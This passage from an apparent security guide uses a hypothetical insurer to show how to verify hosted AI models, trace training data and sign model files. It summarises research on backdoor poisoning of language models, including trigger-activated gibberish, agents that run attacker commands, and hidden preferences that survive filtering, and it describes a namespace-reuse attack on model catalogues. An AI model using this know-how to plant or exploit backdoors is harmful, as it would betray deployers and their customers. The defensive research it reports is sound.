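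Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. The program generates the noise from a starting number called a seed. A customer who knows the seed, the weights and the settings can recreate the noise and work out which token should have won. The test statistic is

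δ = maxᵢ(*zᵢ* + *T gᵢ*) − (*z_c* + *T g_c*)

where *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, *gᵢ* is its noise, *T* is the temperature and *c* is the token that the provider returned. Suppose the temperature is 1 and two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, with noise of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the second token should win and δ is zero. If the provider returned the first, δ is 0.3. Rounding causes a few small gaps like this even on an honest service, while a substitute model causes many more.

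In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The method separated a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. When the provider and the checker used different chips, the method was less sensitive and had trouble detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on one of the two models tested.

Token-DiFR only requires the provider to use an agreed seed, and the customer can choose which answers to check after receiving them. The provider can't escape detection by treating test prompts specially, because any real request might become a test. If the provider substituted 5% of answers, a random check of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For an open-weight model, a customer can start checking without the provider's cooperation by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness that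 the seed controls.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stronger guarantee. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights, and then supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's machines.

This method is too slow for the insurer. For a single step of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, a system called zkLLM took 986 seconds for one stage and 803 for another. Ong and colleagues describe these stages as creating and checking the proof, while Karvonen and colleagues describe them as making the commitment and creating the proof. If Karvonen and colleagues are right, a provider could probably reuse the commitment, but at 803 seconds per token, the proof for one 300-token summary would still take almost three days.

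### Attested hardware

Attestation uses a statement signed by a chip instead of a mathematical proof. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't normally read or alter. When the software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs that hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of software it has reason to trust. If that software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed statement can cover the model too.

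Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation promising because it slows the model much less than a zero-knowledge proof would, but it works only if the provider installs suitable hardware and lets others check it. The customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone must inspect the software, since a valid signature proves only which program ran, not that it works correctly.

TEEs aim to protect a program from the machine's operator, but the operator may have physical access to the chip and could tamper with the memory or try to extract the signing key. Anyone who obtained the key could sign false statements.

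The attestation must also be tied to each answer. Otherwise a provider could attest one machine and answer from another. Wu and colleagues mention extensions that bind an attestation to a specific request. They also mention AEGIS, a system that runs the relay's forwarding software in a protected environment, which the customer checks before sending any text. With AEGIS, the insurer could confirm that the relay ran the approved forwarding code, but it would need separate evidence about the model behind the relay.

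### Models with no public copy

Closed models are the hardest case because the customer has no independent reference. Someone who buys GPT-6 Astra through a relay can compare it with OpenAI's own API, but people often use relays because they can't get or afford official access. The official model may also change, so an old reference could make a relay that serves the right model appear to be serving a different one. For this reason, Wu and colleagues collected new official answers on the same day as their second round of tests.

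If the insurer buys directly from the model's maker, it has no independent copy to compare against. It could compare Claude on Anthropic's service with Claude on Bedrock, and matching answers would suggest that both ran the same model. But because both copies come from Anthropic, a match wouldn't show that this was the model Anthropic had described in its safety tests.

Only someone with a model's weights can check it using TOPLOC or Token-DiFR. For a closed model, that means the maker or an auditor the maker trusts with a copy. Attestation could work without giving anyone a copy. An auditor could test the model inside the maker's own systems and sign a hash of its weights, and the hardware could then confirm to customers that the same weights were processing their requests. Until makers offer this kind of attestation, a customer who needs proof should run an open-weight model on its own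 machines.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Dishonest behaviour it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers and a reference copy | Under $1 per audit, plus running the reference | Special treatment of test prompts; 8-bit versions of small models |
| Rank-Based Uniformity Test | Text answers and a local copy of the weights | 100 requests and 10,000 reference answers | 8-bit versions; substitution of a small share of requests |
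| Random-choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | Text answers from the relay and the official API | 250 requests, $0.003 to $0.048 for the models costed | Special treatment of the five questions |
| Hard factual questions (Wu and colleagues) | Text answers from the relay and the official API | 135 requests per model | A closely related substitute used for some requests |
| TOPLOC | Activation records from the provider, and the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a rerun | Text written by other means; possibly lower precision |
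| Token-DiFR | An agreed seed, the settings and the weights | A rerun of the answers checked | Small changes in settings when the chips differ |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment and proofs from the provider | Many minutes per token | A commitment to weights other than those advertised |
| Hardware attestation | Suitable hardware and software that outsiders can inspect | Much less than a zero-knowledge proof | Physical tampering; answers from a machine outside the attestation |

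## How can a team trace the data and files behind a model?

A team that trains a model, or downloads and runs one, has files that customers of a hosted model do not. For example, an insurer can hash every claim file used to train its classifier and every weights file it deploys. It can then check whether anyone has altered a file, and trace a bad decision back to the data behind it. Hashes cannot show whether the data was falsified before it was hashed, and recent research suggests that a small amount of falsified data can corrupt a model.

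### How little poison a model needs

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks ranging from label flipping to backdoors. Label flipping makes a model worse overall, while a backdoor changes the model's output only when the input contains a trigger, leaving accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. If someone relabelled thousands of the insurer's fraudulent claims as genuine, the classifier would get visibly worse at finding fraud. If someone instead trained it to approve any claim containing a certain odd phrase, the insurer's accuracy tests would look normal.

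Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, got either half or twice that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

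The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. At 20 tokens per weight, the smallest model was trained on about a twentieth as much text with the same number of poisoned documents, and the backdoor was about equally strong.

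The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

Writing gibberish is easy to teach and not very dangerous. Anthropic calls the backdoors simple and the behaviours low-stakes. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

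In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens that included some poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. With the other kind, the largest agent did so on about 10% of prompts. Poisoned and clean models performed almost the same on tests of ordinary ability.

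However, 0.1% of the text was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the weaker kind of trigger, the largest agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The 2025 study therefore does not show that 250 web pages could take over a coding agent. The trend with size is more worrying, because commercial models are far larger than 4 billion weights, but Hu and colleagues could not afford to test whether it continues.

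Fine-tuning data can also contain poisoned examples that a careful reader would miss. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to general questions. They then removed every answer in which their filters found a hint of the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject. The effect persisted despite 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training text as a defence against poisoning, but the paraphrasing result is a good reason not to rely on rewriting alone.

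In these experiments, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of the training sets were entirely poisoned. That could happen to a company that bought a whole dataset from one bad supplier, but these results are a poor guide to what a few bad records would do in a large collection.

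NSA suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, provided there are only a few. This might work against an attack like Draganov and colleagues', which depends on the share of poisoned data. It would probably do little against the backdoors in the 2025 study, which used only 250 poisoned documents and where 20 times as much clean text didn't help. NSA's advice, published five months before that study, now looks too optimistic.

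The figure of 250 doesn't apply to the insurer's classifier, because all these experiments used language models. The insurer's claims also don't come from the open web, so an attacker would have to break into the bucket or the nightly job, or submit false claims through the normal process.

### From a claim file to the weights

The joint guidance from NSA and its partners, which CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced on 22 May 2025, asks organisations to sign their original data and every later revision. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The insurer could apply the advice like this:

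1. The nightly job packs the day's settled claims into one file and computes the file's hash.
2. The job adds an entry to a ledger with the file's name and hash, the number of claims, the account that ran the job, the time, and the hash of the previous entry. A separate signing service signs the entry.
3. When the weekly training run starts, the training job hashes each file as it loads it and compares the result with the ledger.
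4. The job records each conversion it makes, with the hash of the script and the hash of the converted data.
5. When training ends, the signing service signs a final record that ties together the list of input hashes, the conversions, the training code, the settings and the hash of the new weights file.

Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so an intruder who edited or deleted an old entry would break the chain at that point.

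Suppose on a Tuesday in March an intruder with write access to the bucket opens the file for 3 February and marks 40 fraudulent claims as genuine. The file's hash now begins b90a instead of the 7c1e recorded in the ledger. On Sunday the training job loads its 1,095 daily files and finds the mismatch. NSA advises aborting the training and auditing the database when a check fails. The insurer restores the file from a backup, so the classifier never learns from the false labels. If the insurer has switched on the data-access log, it can also see which account wrote to the file.

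Suppose the insurer had kept the hashes but never compared them, and staff discovered a suspicious payment six weeks later. The signed records would show which files went into each weekly version. Staff could compare the February file with its original hash, find the mismatch, and use the bucket's log to date the change. They would know that six versions of the classifier had probably learned from the altered file, and could restore the last version trained before the change. Without these records, they would have to distrust every version trained since 3 February, or retrain from data they could not verify.

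The training job itself needs to hash the copy it loads. If a separate script checked the bucket at noon and the training job read the files at one o'clock, an intruder could change a file in between and restore it after the job had read it.

It matters even more when the insurer computes the first hash. If the intruder had changed the labels in the claims database on the afternoon of 3 February, the nightly job would have hashed the altered file and every later check would have passed. An intruder who took over the nightly job could also submit false entries for signing.

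Claims data also changes for legitimate reasons, such as when investigators find that a paid claim was fraudulent. If staff corrected the old files, the Sunday check would fail almost every week and people would learn to ignore it. NSA recommends storing each lasting update as a new entry, documenting the changes, and having the person who made the revision sign it. The February file then stays as it was, and a later file holds the correction.

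The hashes take up little storage. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 32-byte hash, so 1,095 daily files need about 35 KB. Hashing each of the 11 million claims separately would take about 350 MB and would let the insurer see which claims had changed, not only which day's file. Conversions are harder to track. If an analyst cleans a file by hand in a notebook and uploads the result, the ledger may show a new file with a valid signature but no record of how it was made.

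Hashes can also protect data that comes from outside sources. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change the images there. NSA says that in many cases an attacker can gain enough control of a dataset to poison it for roughly $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. If the compiler of the list publishes a hash for each image, anyone who downloads the dataset can discard the images that have changed.

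A new web crawl has no earlier version to check it against. The NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, and advises organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it for now. This advice seems right for a company like the insurer, but few makers of large language models could follow it.

### Checks on incoming claims

Hashes reveal changes made after the first hash is recorded, but the insurer has to inspect the contents to find data that was already false when it arrived. NSA recommends that organisations search for statistically unusual records (anomaly detection) before training, and clean the data again before every run that adjusts a model.

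Suppose that investigators normally mark 3% of settled claims as fraudulent, so a night's 10,000 claims contain about 300 of them. If the claims are independent of each other, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off if the count fell below about 249. If an intruder changed 100 of the fraud labels in one night, the count would drop to about 200, almost six standard deviations below normal. If the intruder changed only 20, the count would be about 280, and chance alone produces a count that low about one night in eight.

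At twenty labels a night, the shortfall reaches 600 in 30 days. The expected total for the month is 9,000, with a standard deviation of about 93, so a monthly check would easily catch it. At five labels a night, the shortfall would be 150, or 1.6 standard deviations, and neither check would catch it. Real claims also arrive in clusters, for example after a hailstorm, so the insurer would have to set wider limits and would miss more shortfalls.

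Comparing smaller groups of claims would help. If all 150 altered claims came from the same garage, the change might be obvious in that garage's figures but disappear in the total. However, someone has to think of comparing garages, and among several thousand of them, a few will look odd by chance every month.

Filtering text is harder still. Hu and colleagues point out that when a small amount of poisoned text is enough to create a backdoor, a filter has to catch nearly all of it. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and 250 were sufficient, the filter would have to find more than 90% of them. The poisoned documents can also read like ordinary technical prose, which makes them hard to detect. Draganov and colleagues used a model to screen the data and gave it a full description of their attack, but the attack still worked.

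### Downloaded models and abandoned names

To avoid unannounced changes to its hosted summariser, the insurer might download an open-weight model from Hugging Face, a public library where developers share models. It would then need to get the right files. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a familiar model name does not guarantee that the files are the right ones.

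A model on Hugging Face is identified by its author's name followed by the model's name. When an author deleted their account, anyone could register the author's name and upload a different model under the same full name. Any program that downloaded the model by name would then get the new account holder's files.

Saraf and Balassiano searched the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose authors had disappeared. For each catalogue, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing a hidden program. When they deployed the model through the catalogue, the program connected to their servers and gave them access to the environment behind the endpoint. On Google Cloud, this was a container with limited reach. On Azure, they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They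 removed the hidden programs after the demonstration.

A malicious replacement is harder to notice when the original model was transferred than when it was deleted, because a deleted model causes errors until someone takes over its name. When one organisation transfers a model to another, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the original owner later deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and the same programs start to receive the attacker's model. Users would see no interruption that might prompt them to check.

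Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. They showed the attack was practical but did not report that criminals had used it.

They told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose authors have gone and stops customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano still considered the wider risk unsolved, because any program that fetches a model by name alone is exposed. They recommend three precautions:

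- Pin each download to a specific commit, a code that identifies one exact state of the files.
- Copy important models to storage the company controls, after scanning and checking them.
- Search the company's own code for model names, including in default settings and comments, where people tend to overlook them.

Pinning a model to a specific commit works for much the same reason as hashing. An attacker can register the old name, but a request for the original commit will not return the attacker's new files. Palo Alto Networks advertises its security assessments throughout the post, but a company can take all three precautions without buying anything.

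### Signing the model files

A commit code identifies the files but doesn't prove who made them, so the publisher can also sign the model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for this in April on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing format followed in June.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes signing a single manifest that lists the hash of every file. The manifest can include datasets. To check a model, the recipient verifies the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each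 hash with the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't need to change the model's format.

Publishers can sign with a company certificate or a simple key pair. They can also use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates, so there is no permanent key to steal.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of claim that a signature can support. For the insurer's classifier, they might look like this:

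| Claim | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The training account signed a weights file with this hash | Whether the training went properly |
| Provenance | These weights came from these 1,095 files and this script | Whether the files contained false labels |
| Property | This version agreed with examiners on 96% of the test claims | How it treats claims unlike those in the test, including any with a trigger |

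CoSAI wants producers to sign models as early as possible, since someone inside the company could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release. It also wants users to check the signature after downloading a model and again just before loading it. The check before loading would detect whether an intruder had swapped the weights in the registry.

A signature protects nobody unless something refuses the files that fail the check. CoSAI therefore recommends a deployment policy, a set of rules that software applies before a model goes into service. For the classifier, the release step might require that:

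- the signature comes from the insurer's own training account
- every file matches the manifest
- the signed record names an approved dataset and script
- none of the files is in the pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program loads it.

People are most likely to get the rule about the signer wrong. The policy has to list the trusted accounts. A policy that accepted any valid signature would have let through a model uploaded under an abandoned name, because the attacker could have signed it too.

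A rule against unsigned files would also block every outside model whose maker doesn't sign. The insurer could scan and test such a model once, store a copy, and add its own signature to that copy. The signature would mean only that the insurer had accepted these exact files on that date, but it would protect them from later changes.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of a product's parts in a form that software can read. For ordinary programs it names the components and their licences, so a company can quickly check whether it uses a component with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials adds the model, its known limits, its training datasets and the model it was based on. If a public dataset turned out to contain poisoned data, the insurer could search its bills for every model trained on it. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, have both begun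 to add fields for AI.

The list can only be as complete as the information used to make it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected the records of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each of these, they used an automatic tool to produce a CycloneDX bill from the information its publisher had provided. Every bill contained the fields that the format requires, but the fields specific to AI, such as limitations, safety risks and a meaningful description, were often weak or missing.

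The perfect score for required fields reflects only the basic structure needed to identify a model. The gaps matter more because these were the models people downloaded.

A bill produced afterwards from a web page can only contain what the publisher wrote there. Erfan and colleagues describe another tool, AIBoMGen, which creates a signed bill during training that includes hashes of the data and details of the computing environment. With the hashes, the insurer could tell which version of the file for 3 February the job had read. A bill that listed the training data only as "motor claims, 2023–2026" would be accurate whether or not someone had altered that file.

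### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a publisher adopting OMS. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature, and the catalogue was the first major model library to do this. NVIDIA says that it signs each version as part of its publishing process. Signing therefore takes little extra work for the people who release models, which probably matters more to adoption than the quality of the standard.

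OpenSSF also reports an experimental prototype that integrates signatures into Kaggle, Google's library of models and datasets. It signs a model automatically when its author uploads it, so authors don't have to learn anything new. However, a signature made at upload can't reveal tampering that happened earlier on the author's machine.

These examples come from organisations that helped create the standard, and they cover signing but not whether anyone checks the signatures. A signed catalogue offers little protection if most customers download the files without checking them. Erfan and colleagues' 97,940 bills are not evidence of adoption either, because the researchers generated them. Measuring adoption properly would require examining how companies deploy models and counting how many releases a missing or invalid signature would stop.

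### A valid signature on a bad model

The main objection to all this record-keeping is that a signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was safe when it was signed. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A model with a backdoor would still have a valid signature if its publisher had unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages, or if an intruder had controlled the training job when it signed the weights. A valid signature can also belong to a version the publisher has since withdrawn, so the insurer's policy should list approved versions as well as approved signers.

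A signature on a defective model helps customers prove who released it, so CoSAI goes too far in saying that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

NSA wants the makers of large models to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, and to provide evidence that their filters work. Such a certificate is useful, but its value depends on how hard the maker looked. Draganov and colleagues' poison survived filtering so well that even an honest and careful maker might sign a false statement.

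Still, the objection is a reason to use tests alongside signatures. Checking signatures stops anyone without access to the signing process from substituting a model, whether through an abandoned name, a registry swap or a tampered download. Signing also speeds up the response when signed data turns out to be bad, as with the insurer's six suspect versions.

Tests of the finished model can find some of what remains, but not reliably. Draganov and colleagues found that audits that used another model to question the suspect one sometimes detected the hidden preference, but did worse when the preference depended on a trigger. Hu and colleagues conclude that, because nobody can guarantee clean training data, controlling what an agent does is more practical. This can be done by limiting its permissions, running it in isolation and checking risky commands before it executes them. The insurer can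 similarly limit its classifier by sending every claim above €5,000 to an examiner, regardless of the classifier's output. A backdoor that survived every check could then cost the company at most €5,000 per claim.

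## How can a security team combine these signals?

By this stage the insurer could have cloud logs, a ledger of its data files, notices from its providers and regular tests of its hosted model. When something goes wrong, staff have to compare these records, and they can do that only if the records share some fields. If the gateway identifies a request by its own key and the cloud log identifies it by a service account, staff can't trace a claim through both systems.

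### One record for each event

For each event, the insurer should record who acted, which data they used, which model answered, the application's configuration, where the data went and when. The easiest way to record the configuration is to store a hash of the system prompt, temperature, tools and retrieval settings. Staff can then compare the hashes from two events to rule out a change of their own.

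OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for fields like these so that different companies' tools can read the same records. A "span" is its term for the record of one operation, such as a call to a model. The table compares a claim summary with the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* and general conventions.

| Fact | Entry for one summary | OpenTelemetry field | Weak point |
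|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Claims application, for examiner 214 | user.id, from the general conventions | The generative AI list has no field for a user, so software that follows only that list will leave it out |
| Data | Past-claims store, passages 8841 and 9027 | gen_ai.data_source.id, gen_ai.retrieval.documents | The store's ID may stay the same when its contents change |
| Model | Name requested and name returned | gen_ai.request.model, gen_ai.response.model | A dishonest relay can return a false name |
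| Configuration | Hash beginning 4f2c | None for a hash, only for separate settings | The insurer must add its own field |
| Destination | Provider's address | server.address | May show only the gateway |
| Time | Tuesday, 09:14:07 UTC | Start and end of the span | Clocks on different systems must agree |

An application can follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and still leave out the most useful fields. The conventions require only the type of operation and the provider's name for every call, and list the name of the model that answered as "recommended".

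Even the recorded provider name can be wrong. Many hosts accept requests written for OpenAI's API, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* requires software that follows it to record the provider as "openai". A call through a relay could therefore be labeled "openai" no matter which company ran the model. The insurer should also keep the response ID, which may help the provider find the request in its own logs.

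Several coding assistants, including VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, can export records in OpenTelemetry's format, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. By default the records leave out prompts and the details of tool calls, because these may be sensitive. If an intruder hijacked a developer's assistant, the insurer might see a burst of commands but not what they did.

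OpenTelemetry's field names for generative AI may still change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that they were still marked "Development" and had no official release on 21 August. OpenTelemetry has already replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. An alert that searched for the old name could silently stop working after an upgrade, so the insurer should test its alerts whenever it updates this software. It should not delay logging until the names settle, because staff can translate field names later but can't recover data that was never recorded.

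These spans cover model calls. Writes to the bucket appear in the cloud's data-access log, and new releases appear in the deployment record. Staff can match the three sources by account, hash and time.

### Summaries change on a Tuesday

Suppose the nightly job also refreshes the document store, which gives the summariser passages from similar past claims. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, an examiner reports that summaries have stopped mentioning injuries.

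The insurer keeps a fixed set of 50 invented claims, each with ten facts that a good summary should include. The summaries normally contain about 485 of these 500 facts, but on Tuesday morning they contain 410.

Staff first compare the configuration hashes from Monday and Tuesday. If the hashes differed, they would restore Monday's settings and run the test again. Here the hashes match, so three main possible causes remain: a poisoned refresh of the document store, a fault in the gateway, and an update by the model's provider. To tell these apart, staff send the invented claims by three routes, using passages saved the previous week for the two shorter routes.

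| Evidence | Poisoned refresh | Gateway fault | Provider update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims through the whole application | Low score | Low score | Low score |
| Test claims through the gateway, with saved passages | Normal | Low score | Low score |
| Test claims straight to the provider, with saved passages | Normal | Normal | Low score |
| Hourly change test, sent straight to the provider | No alarm | No alarm | Alarms since 03:00 |
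| Data-access log for the document store | Unfamiliar write at 01:52 | Usual job only | Usual job only |
| Deployment record | Nothing new | New gateway settings at 23:40 on Monday | Nothing new |

Comparing scores across the three routes gives better evidence than timing does. If the score recovers when staff bypass the gateway, the fault is almost certainly in the gateway, whereas the timing of a gateway release late on Monday might be a coincidence.

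**Poisoned refresh.** The log shows that the nightly job's account wrote 12 extra documents from an unfamiliar network address. Staff revoke the account's credentials before restoring anything, because an intruder with access could repeat the attack. They then copy the altered documents as evidence, roll the store back to Monday's version and rerun the test.

The same account writes the classifier's training files, so staff check those files against the ledger and hold Sunday's training run until the files match. They also search the log for anything the intruder read, since the insurer may have to notify the affected customers.

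**Gateway fault.** The new settings might send requests to a cheaper model or cut off long prompts. A different model name in the responses would suggest a switch, while a drop in typical input length from 2,100 tokens to 900 would suggest that prompts are being cut off. Staff roll back the settings and pin the route to one provider and model. If nobody admits to the change, staff should treat it as an attack and also revoke the gateway's keys.

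**Provider update.** The insurer can't roll back a model it doesn't control. If its application uses an alias, staff can pin the application to the previous snapshot, provided that snapshot is still available. If the application already uses a snapshot, they can switch to a backup model that has passed the same test, or have examiners read the full claims for a few days.

Staff should also send the provider the time of the first alarm, the response IDs and the test results. Because the claims are invented, staff can include complete prompts and answers without exposing a customer. The test can't distinguish a planned update from a bug or an intrusion at the provider, so they should ask about all three.

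The records also show which summaries to redo. If the fault began at 03:00, staff fixed it at 11:00, and claims arrived evenly through the day, they would need to redo about 3,300 of the day's 10,000 summaries.

This method works best when one fault affects most requests. The system might never retrieve a poisoned document about one garage for the invented claims, although staff could still notice that it had retrieved the same passage for every bad summary. A fault at the provider that affected very few requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, would probably miss all 50 test claims. Two faults at once could make every route look bad, and staff would have to repeat the comparison after fixing the first.

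### Too many alarms

The hourly change test was useful on Tuesday because staff believed it. They might not have after false alarms the previous Thursday and the Sunday before that. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 88 false alarms per endpoint.

Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint-year in their logprob study. At that rate, only about one alarm in 100 would be real, even if the insurer's test caught every change. The true share may be higher, because the study counted only large changes. Still, a company with 20 endpoints would get about 1,750 false alarms a year. At half an hour each, they would take about half of one employee's working time.

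A persistence rule reduces the number of false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. If the hourly tests are independent, two consecutive false alarms occur about 0.9 times a year (8,760 × 0.01²), and three occur about once in 114 years. However, the rule also delays detection. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, three alarms in a row take about five hours on average, and a fault that lasted only two hours would never trigger the three-alarm rule.

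In practice, the tests may not be independent. Chauvin and colleagues compared one day's samples with the previous day's and repeated the comparison every hour, so neighbouring tests shared most of their data. With this overlap, the average would still be 88 false alarms a year, but the alarms would cluster and could trigger a three-in-a-row rule. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by collecting new samples for every test.

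The team should also compare them with a large, fixed reference sample. A small sample could be unusual by chance and make every later test look suspicious. If the reference moved forward each hour, it would soon include data from after a real change, and the alarms would stop before the rule took effect.

### Control charts and two-stage tests

Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, suit measurements such as the daily score on the invented claims. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes monitoring deployed models in the same way. The team chooses a score, measures its normal behaviour and raises an alarm at time

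τ = the first *t* at which *Wₜ* > *b*

where *Wₜ* is a statistic calculated from the scores so far and *b* is the threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

The simplest control chart, a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a score is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. According to Analyse-it, which makes statistical software, this produces one false alarm per 370 observations on average. That is about one a year for a daily score, or one every 15 days for an hourly score. Adding three common rules for detecting suspicious patterns raises the false alarm rate to one in 92 observations.

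A Shewhart chart is slow to notice small changes. If the average score fell by one standard deviation, a day's score would cross the limit only about 2.3% of the time, so the alarm would take 44 days on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

*Cₜ* = max(0, *Cₜ*₋₁ + *zₜ* − *k*)

Here *zₜ* is the number of standard deviations by which the day's score falls below its usual average, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when *C* passes a limit, *h*. The team can keep a second total to detect unusually high scores.

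*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university slides, recommends setting *k* to half the size of the shift the team wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5, and a common choice for *h* is 5. Suppose the shortfalls over seven days are 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.3, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.6. The running total is then 0.7, 1.0, 2.0, 1.8, 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2, which triggers an alarm on the seventh day. None of these shortfalls would have triggered the Shewhart chart's three-standard-deviation rule.

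With these settings, a CUSUM chart takes about ten observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, according to SigmaXL, another maker of statistical software. Starting the total at 2.5 instead of zero cuts this to about six, with one false alarm per 430 observations. This head start is useful after a repair, when the fault might still be there.

For the invented claims, one standard deviation would be about four facts out of 500 if the summariser omitted each fact independently. The insurer would need a chart to judge a fall from 485 to 481, though not one from 485 to 410. But a summary that leaves out one fact may be more likely to leave out others, so the insurer should measure the normal variation over at least a month. The published false-alarm rates also assume independent scores. Xie warns that this assumption often fails in live use, because users respond to earlier answers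 and the documents a model retrieves change. Fixed test claims with saved passages avoid both problems.

A two-stage test is probably the best way to reduce false alarms from hourly testing. The insurer runs the cheap change test every hour and sends the invented claims only when that test raises an alarm. If the claims test also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the change test's, the 88 false alarms a year fall to about 0.9. Chauvin and colleagues recommend logprob tracking as a sensitive first check that leads to a fuller investigation.

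They also describe DailyBench, a project that shows why the cheap stage matters. It ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, and its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, or about 25 cents per model per run. At that price, running the fuller test only after an alarm would cost about $22 a year per endpoint.

If the second stage finds nothing, the first alarm was either false or caused by a change that didn't affect the test claims. Staff can record the alarm and move on. The insurer should still run the invented claims once a day, because the hourly test can miss changes that affect only longer answers.

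### What posture tools can see

Security vendors sell "posture management" tools, which check how securely a company has set up its systems. Wiz's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* distinguishes three kinds. Cloud tools look for misconfigured infrastructure, data tools protect sensitive data, and AI tools look for problems such as exposed weights, poisoned training data and AI accounts with too many permissions.

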